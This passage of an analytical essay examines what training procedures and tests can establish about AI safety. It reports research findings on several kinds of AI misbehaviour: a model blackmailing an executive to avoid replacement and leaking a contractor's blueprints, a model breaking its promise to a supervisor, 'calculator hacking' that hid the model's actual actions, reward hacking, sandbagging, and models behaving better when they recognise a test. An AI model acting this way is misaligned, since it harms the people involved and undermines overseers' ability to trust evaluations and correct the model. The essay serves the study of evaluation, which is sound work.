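The conclusion follows only if three conditions hold, and each is hard to meet with neural networks. First, δ must be zero, because otherwise this policy may come from one of the runs that went wrong. Second, the policy must run in an environment that the claim covers. Third, all of its training must match the procedure in the claim, including any later fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

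### One procedure, many policies

One training procedure can produce neural networks that behave very differently even if they look the same on the usual test, which uses unseen examples from the same source as the training data. Testing one network therefore may not show how another will behave. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls such a procedure *underspecified*. It compares models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights. The models scored alike on the usual tests but differed on stress tests, which change the inputs in ways a model might meet in use.

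*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the X-rays come from a hospital where 90 per cent of patients have pneumonia and half from one where 10 per cent do. A classifier that only identifies the hospital is right 90 per cent of the time, and so is one that looks for signs of disease in the lungs but makes a mistake in one case out of ten. At a third hospital, the classifier that examines the lungs should do about as well as before, while the other would have no basis for its predictions. More X-rays from the first two hospitals would not reveal a difference in accuracy, and something as trivial as the random seed may decide which classifier the developer gets.

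Zhong (2026) reports an extreme case in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*. Zhong trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. The model scored each of its answers from 0 to 9, and training used that score as the reward. Half the runs used one wording of the request for a score and half used another. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, all 60 versions differed somewhat. Some claimed human-like feelings, while others spoke as a Party loyalist, wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense or declared that their own draft deserved full marks. Although Zhong calls this a toy project, and a reward with no fixed criteria leaves far more to chance than a company's training would, an evaluator who tested one of the 60 versions would know little about the others.

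Small differences between models at the start of training can grow because reinforcement learning tends to strengthen what a model already does. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer dynamics". In the simplest policy-gradient method, the push on a strategy equals its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose a model solves a task by cheating 20 per cent of the time, solves it honestly 10 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. If cheating earns a reward of 1, honest work 1.2 and failure 0, the average is 0.32. The push is then 0.2 × 0.68, or about 0.14, on cheating and 0.1 × 0.88, or about 0.09, on honest work. Training therefore favours cheating at first, although honest work earns a higher reward. If the two starting frequencies were reversed, the same reward and update rule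 would favour honest work from the start.

### A wrong goal from a correct reward

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is exactly right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent could still get past the enemies and obstacles, but it ran to the end of the level and missed the coin.

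The CoinRun failure is easy to fix. It became rarer as Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly more often during training. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the fix depends on noticing that the coin and the end of the level always coincided, and nobody has a list of such coincidences for the data used to train a large language model. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists other ways a model can do well in training and act unsafely elsewhere, such as when an attacker finds a worst-case prompt or human oversight lapses.

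The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The *base objective* is what the training procedure scores, here collecting the coin. If the trained policy itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, that goal is its *learned objective*, which the paper calls the mesa-objective. Training scores the policy's behaviour against the base objective and does not measure the learned objective, so two policies with different learned objectives score the same as long as they act alike in training. This also applies to methods such as MONA, which change what training reinforces but still score only behaviour.

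Hubinger and colleagues worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a policy understands that it is in training and behaves well to avoid being modified. The CoinRun agent is not deceptive in this way, and it may have only a habit of running right rather than an objective in their sense.

Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) questions a related assumption, that a policy trained on reward must have reward as its goal. Turner points out that reward is a training signal that strengthens whatever computation led to it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats one of Turner's examples, an AI with a pattern that amounts to "if the trash detector activates near the centre of view, grab the trash". Clearing up trash earns reward, so training strengthens the pattern, but the pattern doesn't refer to reward. If someone disconnected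 the reward and stopped the training, the AI would keep grabbing trash.

If Turner is right, a policy trained on a badly chosen reward need not learn to seek that reward. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot infer a policy's goals from a well-chosen reward. Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking is avoidable, but not how often training produces it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

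Companies often fine-tune a finished model, training it a little further for a particular job. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant supplies code with security holes and does not warn the user. The model then misbehaved on topics far from programming, giving misaligned answers to a selected set of open-ended questions about a fifth of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The code was equally insecure in both versions, so the model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would supply it without a warning.

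The learning algorithm, as defined here, includes all the data, so anyone who fine-tunes a model has used a new algorithm, and the claim about the old one no longer applies. Emergent misalignment shows that this matters even when the new data are few and concern a narrow subject.

Reinforcement learning can cause a similar spread without anyone choosing bad examples. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on overt reward hacking also misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tests for this effect outside a company's training pipeline. Some misalignment emerged in its experiments, which use programming problems with deliberate loopholes and exclude problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try.

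One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, which gives the model an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour during training, such as that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. Another is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. According to Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview about this research, models treated in these ways appeared almost entirely aligned under ordinary testing, but the misalignment often came back when a prompt resembled the context in which they had learned it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. The model generally behaved normally but became misaligned when a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt had nothing to do with food. An evaluator who did not know about the recipes would have no reason to test prompts about the sea.

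Reading the training data helps in the seafood example but may not always help. Qureshi also describes *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes traits to another through data that look unrelated to those traits. In the best-known case, a model taught to prefer owls wrote apparently meaningless sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

### Which traits training favours

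Despite these results, a training procedure might still make some traits much more likely than others without determining what the policy does. If researchers can find out which traits, then knowing how a developer trained a model would help predict which ones it has.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a tool from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form, it gives the change in the average level of a trait from one generation to the next:

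change in average trait = Cov(trait, reproductive success) / average reproductive success

In training, reward corresponds to reproductive success. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 50 flatter the user, and the grader checks only whether an answer is correct. By chance or for some hidden reason, 30 of the flattering answers and 20 of the others are correct. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the Price equation predicts that the share of flattering answers will rise by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. If each of the 50 correct answers were copied twice to make the next 100, 60 of them would flatter. Flattery would spread even though the grader never checked for it, because the flattering answers happened to be correct more often.

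In the paper's simplest experiment, a hidden quality determined the reward, and the researchers set how strongly a separate trait correlated with that quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both curves. The trait could not change if none of the available actions displayed it. The equation also tracked traits during the training of small language models, though these are much simpler than commercial models.

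In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework intended as a general account of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it against measurements from several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

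A hypothetical example shows why variety might have this effect. If 10,000 training episodes are split evenly among ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them has about 1,000 chances to be reinforced. With 1,000 environments, it has about ten. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can succeed in any environment, so it has up to 10,000 chances in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis using a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if the policy was very unlikely to reason that way at the start.

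This is awkward for developers because varied training is also what fixes the CoinRun agent. Moving the coin penalises an agent that heads for the wall, but no similar change penalises an agent that correctly works out what the grader rewards, since it scores well wherever the grader works as intended. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is just one of a family of motivations that would do well in training, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

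Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking in a real training run. A model that cares about the task and one that cares about the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards the task, so the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature f, such as double quotation marks in code, and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents swap the two preferences. The measure is

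gap = R(grader prefers f, leadership opposes it) − R(leadership prefers f, grader opposes it),

where R is the share of answers that have the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each authority likes and never how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to copy. Setting two authorities against each other is essential. In early trials with documents about one authority, models inferred that the others must want the same thing.

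The researchers checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases, except for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three out of four evaluations.

They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew between the early and late stages. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the later model had not simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

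In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. This time the documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
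|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour by 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early version. An evaluator who saw only the 9 per cent would think the late version was more honest than the early one.

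Højmark and colleagues limit their claim about reward-seeking to the kinds of task they tested, nearly all of which were coding tasks. On two of their four main coding evaluations, the rise was smaller and the evidence was mixed. The run also left out safety training, so the figures do not apply to the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

The effect may also depend on details of training that nobody has identified. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but it did not appear. Reinforcement learning did change how often Olmo comments that it may be in a test, which *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured across training. The rate was about 1 per cent during pretraining, rose substantially when the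 model learned from example answers, collapsed when it learned from comparisons between answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. Roughly three extra weeks of reinforcement learning about doubled it.

The claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers is therefore too coarse to be a law. A usable law would have to account for the starting model, the variety of tasks, the amount of training and the order of the stages. Applying the Price equation requires even more information, because the developer has to measure how each trait correlates with reward and can only do that for traits it has thought of.

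### Applying an algorithm claim to a single policy

A claim about a training algorithm gives a starting probability that a policy it produced is safe. If 95 per cent of training runs produce a safe policy, and we know only that a policy came from one of those runs, we should be 95 per cent confident that it is safe. A single test result can change that. Suppose that 80 per cent of unsafe policies try to read the grading script during a test, and 4 per cent of safe ones do. Among 1,000 policies, 40 of the 50 unsafe ones would try it, and so would 38 of the 950 safe ones. A policy that tries it is therefore more likely than not to be unsafe, and the developer should not release it, even though it is still true that 95 per cent of runs produce a safe policy.

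Similar reasoning applies when a developer infers, as Anthropic has, that a new model is safe because earlier models trained in similar ways have a good record. The strength of that inference depends on what changed between the models, and the insecure code experiment shows that even a narrow change in the training data can matter.

Some facts about a training procedure do apply to every policy it produces, such as which actions it never had a chance to reinforce. But a policy can still pick up behaviour that was never directly reinforced, as the insecure code example shows.

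Knowing the training procedure also helps an evaluator decide what to test. An evaluator who knows that a model was trained on harmful seafood recipes can ask it about the sea. If an automatic grader scored the model's code during training, the evaluator can vary the information it is given about the grader and see whether its honesty changes. Developers already have this information, but an outside evaluator who receives only the finished model has to guess it.

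## What tests of a trained policy can establish

An evaluator can run a model and record what it does without knowing how the developer trained it. Such a test is evidence for a policy claim, which is about one fixed policy in a stated class of environments. How strong the evidence is depends on how many tests the evaluator runs and how closely they resemble real use. But the evaluator first has to know which policy the claim is about.

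### Which policy is under test

Most products built on a language model add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. An evaluator can either treat this prompt as something the policy observes, so that the policy is the weights alone, or fix the prompt and count it as part of the policy.

The choice matters because the prompt can change behaviour a great deal. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. When the system prompt told Claude Opus 4 to serve American interests, which conflicted with the company's new strategy, it tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs. Adding three instructions to the prompt, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, reduced the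 rate to 37 per cent. In another scenario, the model leaked a military contractor's blueprints to a competitor in 2 to 84 per cent of runs, depending on which of eight goals the prompt contained.

The weights were the same throughout. If "policy" means the weights alone, a safety claim has to hold for every system prompt in the stated class. If the policy also includes the prompt, each prompt makes a different policy, and a good result for one does not show that the others are safe.

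Tools and memory also raise the question of what counts as part of the policy. Claude could attempt blackmail only because it could send email without anyone's approval. An assistant with memory stores notes from conversations and reads them in later ones. If those notes counted as part of the policy, the policy would change with every conversation and test results would immediately be out of date. Treating the notes as input is more practical, but then a test that starts with an empty memory covers only new users.

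| What counts as the policy | What the tests have to vary | What calls for new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | System prompts, tools, stored notes, users' requests | Fine-tuning |
| Weights and system prompt | Tools, stored notes, users' requests | Fine-tuning or a new prompt |
| Weights, system prompt and tools | Stored notes, users' requests | Fine-tuning, a new prompt or a new tool |

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it produces a new policy on all three definitions. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers have found that fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new data are harmless. Results for the original model can help testers decide what to test again, but they cannot replace the new tests. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model therefore has another policy to account for each time a customer does so.

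Even an unmodified model can behave differently from week to week. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked several kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the typical variation while a single model was in use was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. OpenAI updated system prompts during that time, so some of the variation may come from changes to the policy in the wider sense.

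### Capability and propensity

Evaluators run two main kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do, such as how often it deceives users.

A capability test should give the model every chance to succeed, because a single success proves the capability. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a hacking evaluation by Anthropic that allowed 30 attempts at each task. A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts has a 79 per cent chance of at least one success in 30. Failure is weaker evidence, since the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools, or might have *sandbagged*, meaning deliberately underperformed.

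The 5 per cent is the figure that matters for propensity, and it is informative only if the test conditions are typical of use. The blackmail scenario was not typical, because Anthropic's researchers revised it repeatedly to make blackmail more likely and ruled out the harmless alternatives. None of the models attempted blackmail in control versions with no threat to the model and no conflict of goals. The 96 per cent therefore cannot be used to estimate how often Claude Opus 4 would blackmail its users, but it shows that the model can cause serious harm in at least one environment. That is enough to refute any policy claim that covers that environment.

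A good result in the same scenario proves much less. *From 8B to Frontier* tried similar scenarios on later models and found that several recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved in at most 1 per cent of runs. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, never attempted blackmail but leaked secrets 49 per cent of the time. An evaluator who tested only for blackmail would have rated it as safe as the best commercial models.

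### What a clean record shows

Suppose a policy fails with probability p on each use, and an evaluator runs n independent tests. The chance that every test is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, the evaluator solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same calculation, done exactly, gave the 59 successful training runs needed to show that fewer than one run in twenty goes wrong.

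After 10,000 tests without a failure, a policy's failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of uses. At 0.03 per cent, a product used a million times a day would fail about 300 times a day. The true rate may be zero, but a policy with a 0.03 per cent failure rate would pass all 10,000 tests about one time in twenty.

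Many published test sets are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 0.57 per cent, or 5,700 failures a day in the same product. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a test with 313 prompts will produce no harmful replies 73 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance to 5 per cent takes nearly 3,000 prompts.

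Whether this is good enough depends on the harm. A developer might accept 300 clumsy replies a day, but not 300 deleted databases. Showing that a failure happens less than once in ten million uses takes about 30 million tests with no failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits Littlewood and Strigini (1993) with the general point that demonstrating very small failure probabilities requires very many trials.

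The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests consist of 100 prompts with 100 runs each. If a failure depends mostly on the prompt, the evaluator has in effect run 100 tests, and up to 3 per cent of prompts could still cause failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* examined zero or near-zero results that AI developers had published. One came from repeated runs of a single task, while others counted tasks with several attempts at each. A reader cannot calculate a bound from "0 per cent" without knowing the number of trials and how the developer chose them.

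Finally, the rule of three assumes that the prompts in deployment come from the same source as the prompts in the test. Attackers break this assumption because they search for failures. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a model's refusals, ordinary users will rarely come across it, but an attacker who uses a script to try 10,000 prompts has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it.

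### When users differ from the tests

A policy claim covers every environment in its class, but an average over tests can hide an environment where the policy is unsafe. Suppose a medical chatbot harms vulnerable users, who make up 2 per cent of its users, with one reply in 100, and everyone else with one reply in 10,000. The average is about 0.03 per cent, which might meet the developer's limit even though vulnerable users face 100 times the risk of the others.

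*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a difference in advice about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Another language model then scored each reply twice, once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile, on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

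The replies were identical in both conditions. The expected harm changed only because the recipient changed, as with the insulin doses.

Users often describe their circumstances, and the model can adjust its advice. Kempermann and colleagues therefore added up to five facts about the user to each prompt. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose to nearly 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. The exact numbers depend on the judge, which the researchers did not check against human experts. But generic tests overstated safety for vulnerable users with all three models and in both subjects, so that finding is more secure than the two-point difference.

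Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on real conversations. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had the new model write a new one. They then counted the misbehaviour in these replies to predict how often it would occur after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of this work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

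The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live product, and suspect the software that generated the replies in particular. Running more simulated conversations would have made the forecast more precise without correcting this error.

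Some failures appear only when people give a model new kinds of work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited access.

### Models that recognise tests

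A model may also behave differently because it has detected the test. Anthropic looked for this in the blackmail scenario by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Across 500 runs, the model stated that the situation was real in 21.4 per cent, stated that it was a test in 64.8 per cent, and did not commit to either in the rest. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs it called real and 6.5 per cent of those it called a test.

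Pooling all the runs in which the model took a view on whether the scenario was real or a test gives a blackmail rate of about 19 per cent. That rate depends on how convincing the scenario was as well as on how the model behaves. The model blackmailed less often when it concluded that it was being tested, but this does not prove that detecting the test caused the better behaviour. Anthropic did not control which conclusion the model reached, and it warns that the model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its actions.

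Experiments that change a model's internal activity give more direct evidence about causes. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. These features may also affect behavior in other ways, so reduced awareness of being tested may not explain all of the increase in misbehavior.

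Detecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it sees no real consequences. This became a practical concern in 2026, when models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that tests make a model look safer than it is.

Estimates of how often models recognise tests depend on the measure used. Williams and colleagues used three measures on GPT-5.2. They showed transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's original reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how others will monitor or grade it.

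| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% |

The model also classified nearly all ordinary capability tests as tests, mainly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Recognising an exam takes little sophistication, and it does not show that the model will behave differently in one.

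*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) compared 12 models on 746 transcripts and got less extreme results. It measured the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family.

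Li and colleagues also give reasons to doubt the exact figures. All the models they examined tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, so the choice of transcripts can change the ranking. A set of questions that works well for one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08, which is more than many of the differences between models. Asking directly gives an upper bound on how well a model recognizes tests unprompted, because a model that can identify a test when asked may never consider the question on its own. This bound assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

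Reading a model's reasoning is likely to miss some cases where the model recognises that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with *probes*, simple formulas that read information from a network's internal activity. At the best layer of each network, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the probe barely predicted which outputs would contain one. The test prompts differed from the real ones in topic and style, so the probe may partly have detected those differences.

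*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also finds that in open models, detecting a test is only weakly linked to behaving differently. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that many models can tell common tests from real use, and that this probably changes what they do in some scenarios, but there is no general figure for the size of the effect.

Suppose, as a worst case for the rule of three, that a model recognises 95 per cent of 10,000 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 500 tests provide evidence about its behaviour when it takes a situation to be real. If all 500 are clean, the upper bound on its failure rate in such situations is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. At a million uses a day, that allows 6,000 failures a day, instead of the 300 allowed if all 10,000 tests counted. If the model recognises every test, the rule gives no bound. Heidari and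 colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because its output so often included statements that it was in a test.

### The undecidability objection

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is the basis for a mathematical objection to any attempt to establish safety by examining a finished policy. It shows that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, such as never sending a harmful command, unless all programs have that property or none do.

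No procedure can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever send a harmful command. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P in isolation and sends a harmful command if P ever finishes. This agent is harmful exactly when P finishes, so a perfect checker for harmful commands would also reveal whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned.

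But a developer does not need to decide the matter for every possible program. The theorem allows a proof that one particular policy is safe, and it allows a checker that sometimes returns "unknown". A developer could deploy only the policies such a checker approves, though this would mean rejecting some safe ones.

Melo and colleagues themselves argue for building AI from operations with proven properties, rather than trying to verify an arbitrary model afterwards. They would also require every model to stop after a finite number of steps. The proof depends on programs that may run forever, so this requirement removes the difficulty.

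For a single reply from a language model, size is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. The network performs a limited number of steps on an input of limited length, so in principle someone could check every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Researchers have proved useful properties of much smaller networks, including one for preventing aircraft collisions, by reasoning about whole ranges of inputs at once. Such a proof also needs a mathematical definition of the harm, which is easier to write for a collision than for bad financial advice.

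### Better tests, audits and interpretability

To base safety claims on the trained policy, evaluators need tests that more closely resemble real use. Replaying conversations helps measure common failures, but OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. A test of a million conversations has a 90 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million.

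Evaluators can test for rarer failures by concentrating on risky situations and then correcting for how rarely those situations occur, as Williams and colleagues suggest. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves deleting files. If 10,000 tests of such conversations find no failures, the failure rate among them is at most about 0.03 per cent. These failures then affect at most 0.00003 per cent of all conversations, or about one in 3.3 million. Getting the same bound from ordinary conversations would take ten million tests. This method reduces the number of tests only for dangers that the evaluator has thought of.

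Agents are harder to test realistically because their actions change files and websites. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools, and asked a third to tell the imitation from a real run. At first, the imitation passed as real 11.6 per cent of the time. When the second model had access to the original run, the code and records of earlier tool use, that rose to 49.5 per cent, about what would be expected if the third model were guessing.

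Outside auditors rarely have private conversations to replay. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public conversations could be used instead. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from a public collection were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The public-data forecasts are accurate enough to catch a large increase in misbehaviour. IAPS's policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* recommends standard access for independent evaluators and keeping models' reasoning readable. An auditor also needs to confirm that the product has the same weights, system prompt and tools as the version tested.

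Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, could help determine whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test. An evaluator might suppress the internal activity linked to that recognition and repeat the test. This method is still unreliable. When Heidari and colleagues altered the internal activity of Qwen3-32B, the model sometimes returned empty replies. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* adds that the purpose a model attributes to a test also matters. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described the test as measuring its abilities than when it described it as measuring its limits.

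Evaluators can try a detection method on models known to behave differently in tests and in use before relying on it for a commercial model, where nobody knows whether such a difference exists. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to add a certain kind of label to their code more often in test-like situations. When they suppressed every detected mention of testing in the main model's reasoning, it still added the labels more often in those situations, by 7 percentage points. Because they had trained the difference into the model, they knew that the absence of such mentions was misleading.

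## The arguments that safety is not a property of the model

Several writers deny that a trained model can itself be safe or unsafe, although anyone who tests a model for safety assumes it can. Some argue that a model lacks the information to tell harmful uses from harmless ones. Others argue that accidents arise from the way parts combine, and still others say that calling a model unsafe hides who is responsible. If they are right, a developer who tests only the model is examining the wrong thing, and running more tests will not fix that.

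### Missing context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University gave the best-known version of this view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay for their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a page that steals their password or infects their computer. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click, and an honest colleague might send almost the same text. The harm comes from the linked page, which isn't part of the model's input when it writes the email.

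Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether an output is misuse often depends on facts about its use, such as where a link leads.
2. A model acts only on its input, and a person who intends harm can leave those facts out.
3. The model therefore has to treat a harmful request and a harmless one alike whenever they look alike.
4. Refusing both would block too much legitimate use, so the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

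Suppose that one in 1,000 requests for an urgent work email comes from a criminal, and that nothing in the text distinguishes those requests from legitimate ones. A model that refuses 90 per cent of the criminal requests must then refuse 90 per cent of the legitimate ones too. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 90 phishing emails and 89,910 legitimate emails.

The same argument applies to disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. A student can cheat on homework without hiding anything, because a model cannot tell an assigned essay question from one asked out of curiosity.

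The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument also applies, though less strongly, to many accidents, biased outputs and cases of reward hacking. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether the person in the picture consented. They added that many developers block all nude images and that this is a worthwhile trade-off, while blocking all emails would not be. So a model can prevent a kind of misuse without the context if its developer is willing to give up the whole category, including its legitimate uses. That loss is greater for some categories than for others.

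Narayanan and Kapoor make four recommendations. The first is to put the main defences where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, stop phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. The second is to assess marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds to what people can do with existing tools. In 2024 they judged that openly released models added little risk when used to find software flaws automatically, but a lot when used to create intimate images of people without their consent.

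The other two recommendations concern red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor think testers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders have time to prepare. They consider it pointless to ask whether someone can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. They also think outside parties should lead red teaming, because developers have a reason to do it badly. If a developer builds an excellent hacking tool from its own model and can't prevent others from doing the same, it has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that people can use for attacks.

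### Removing dangerous knowledge

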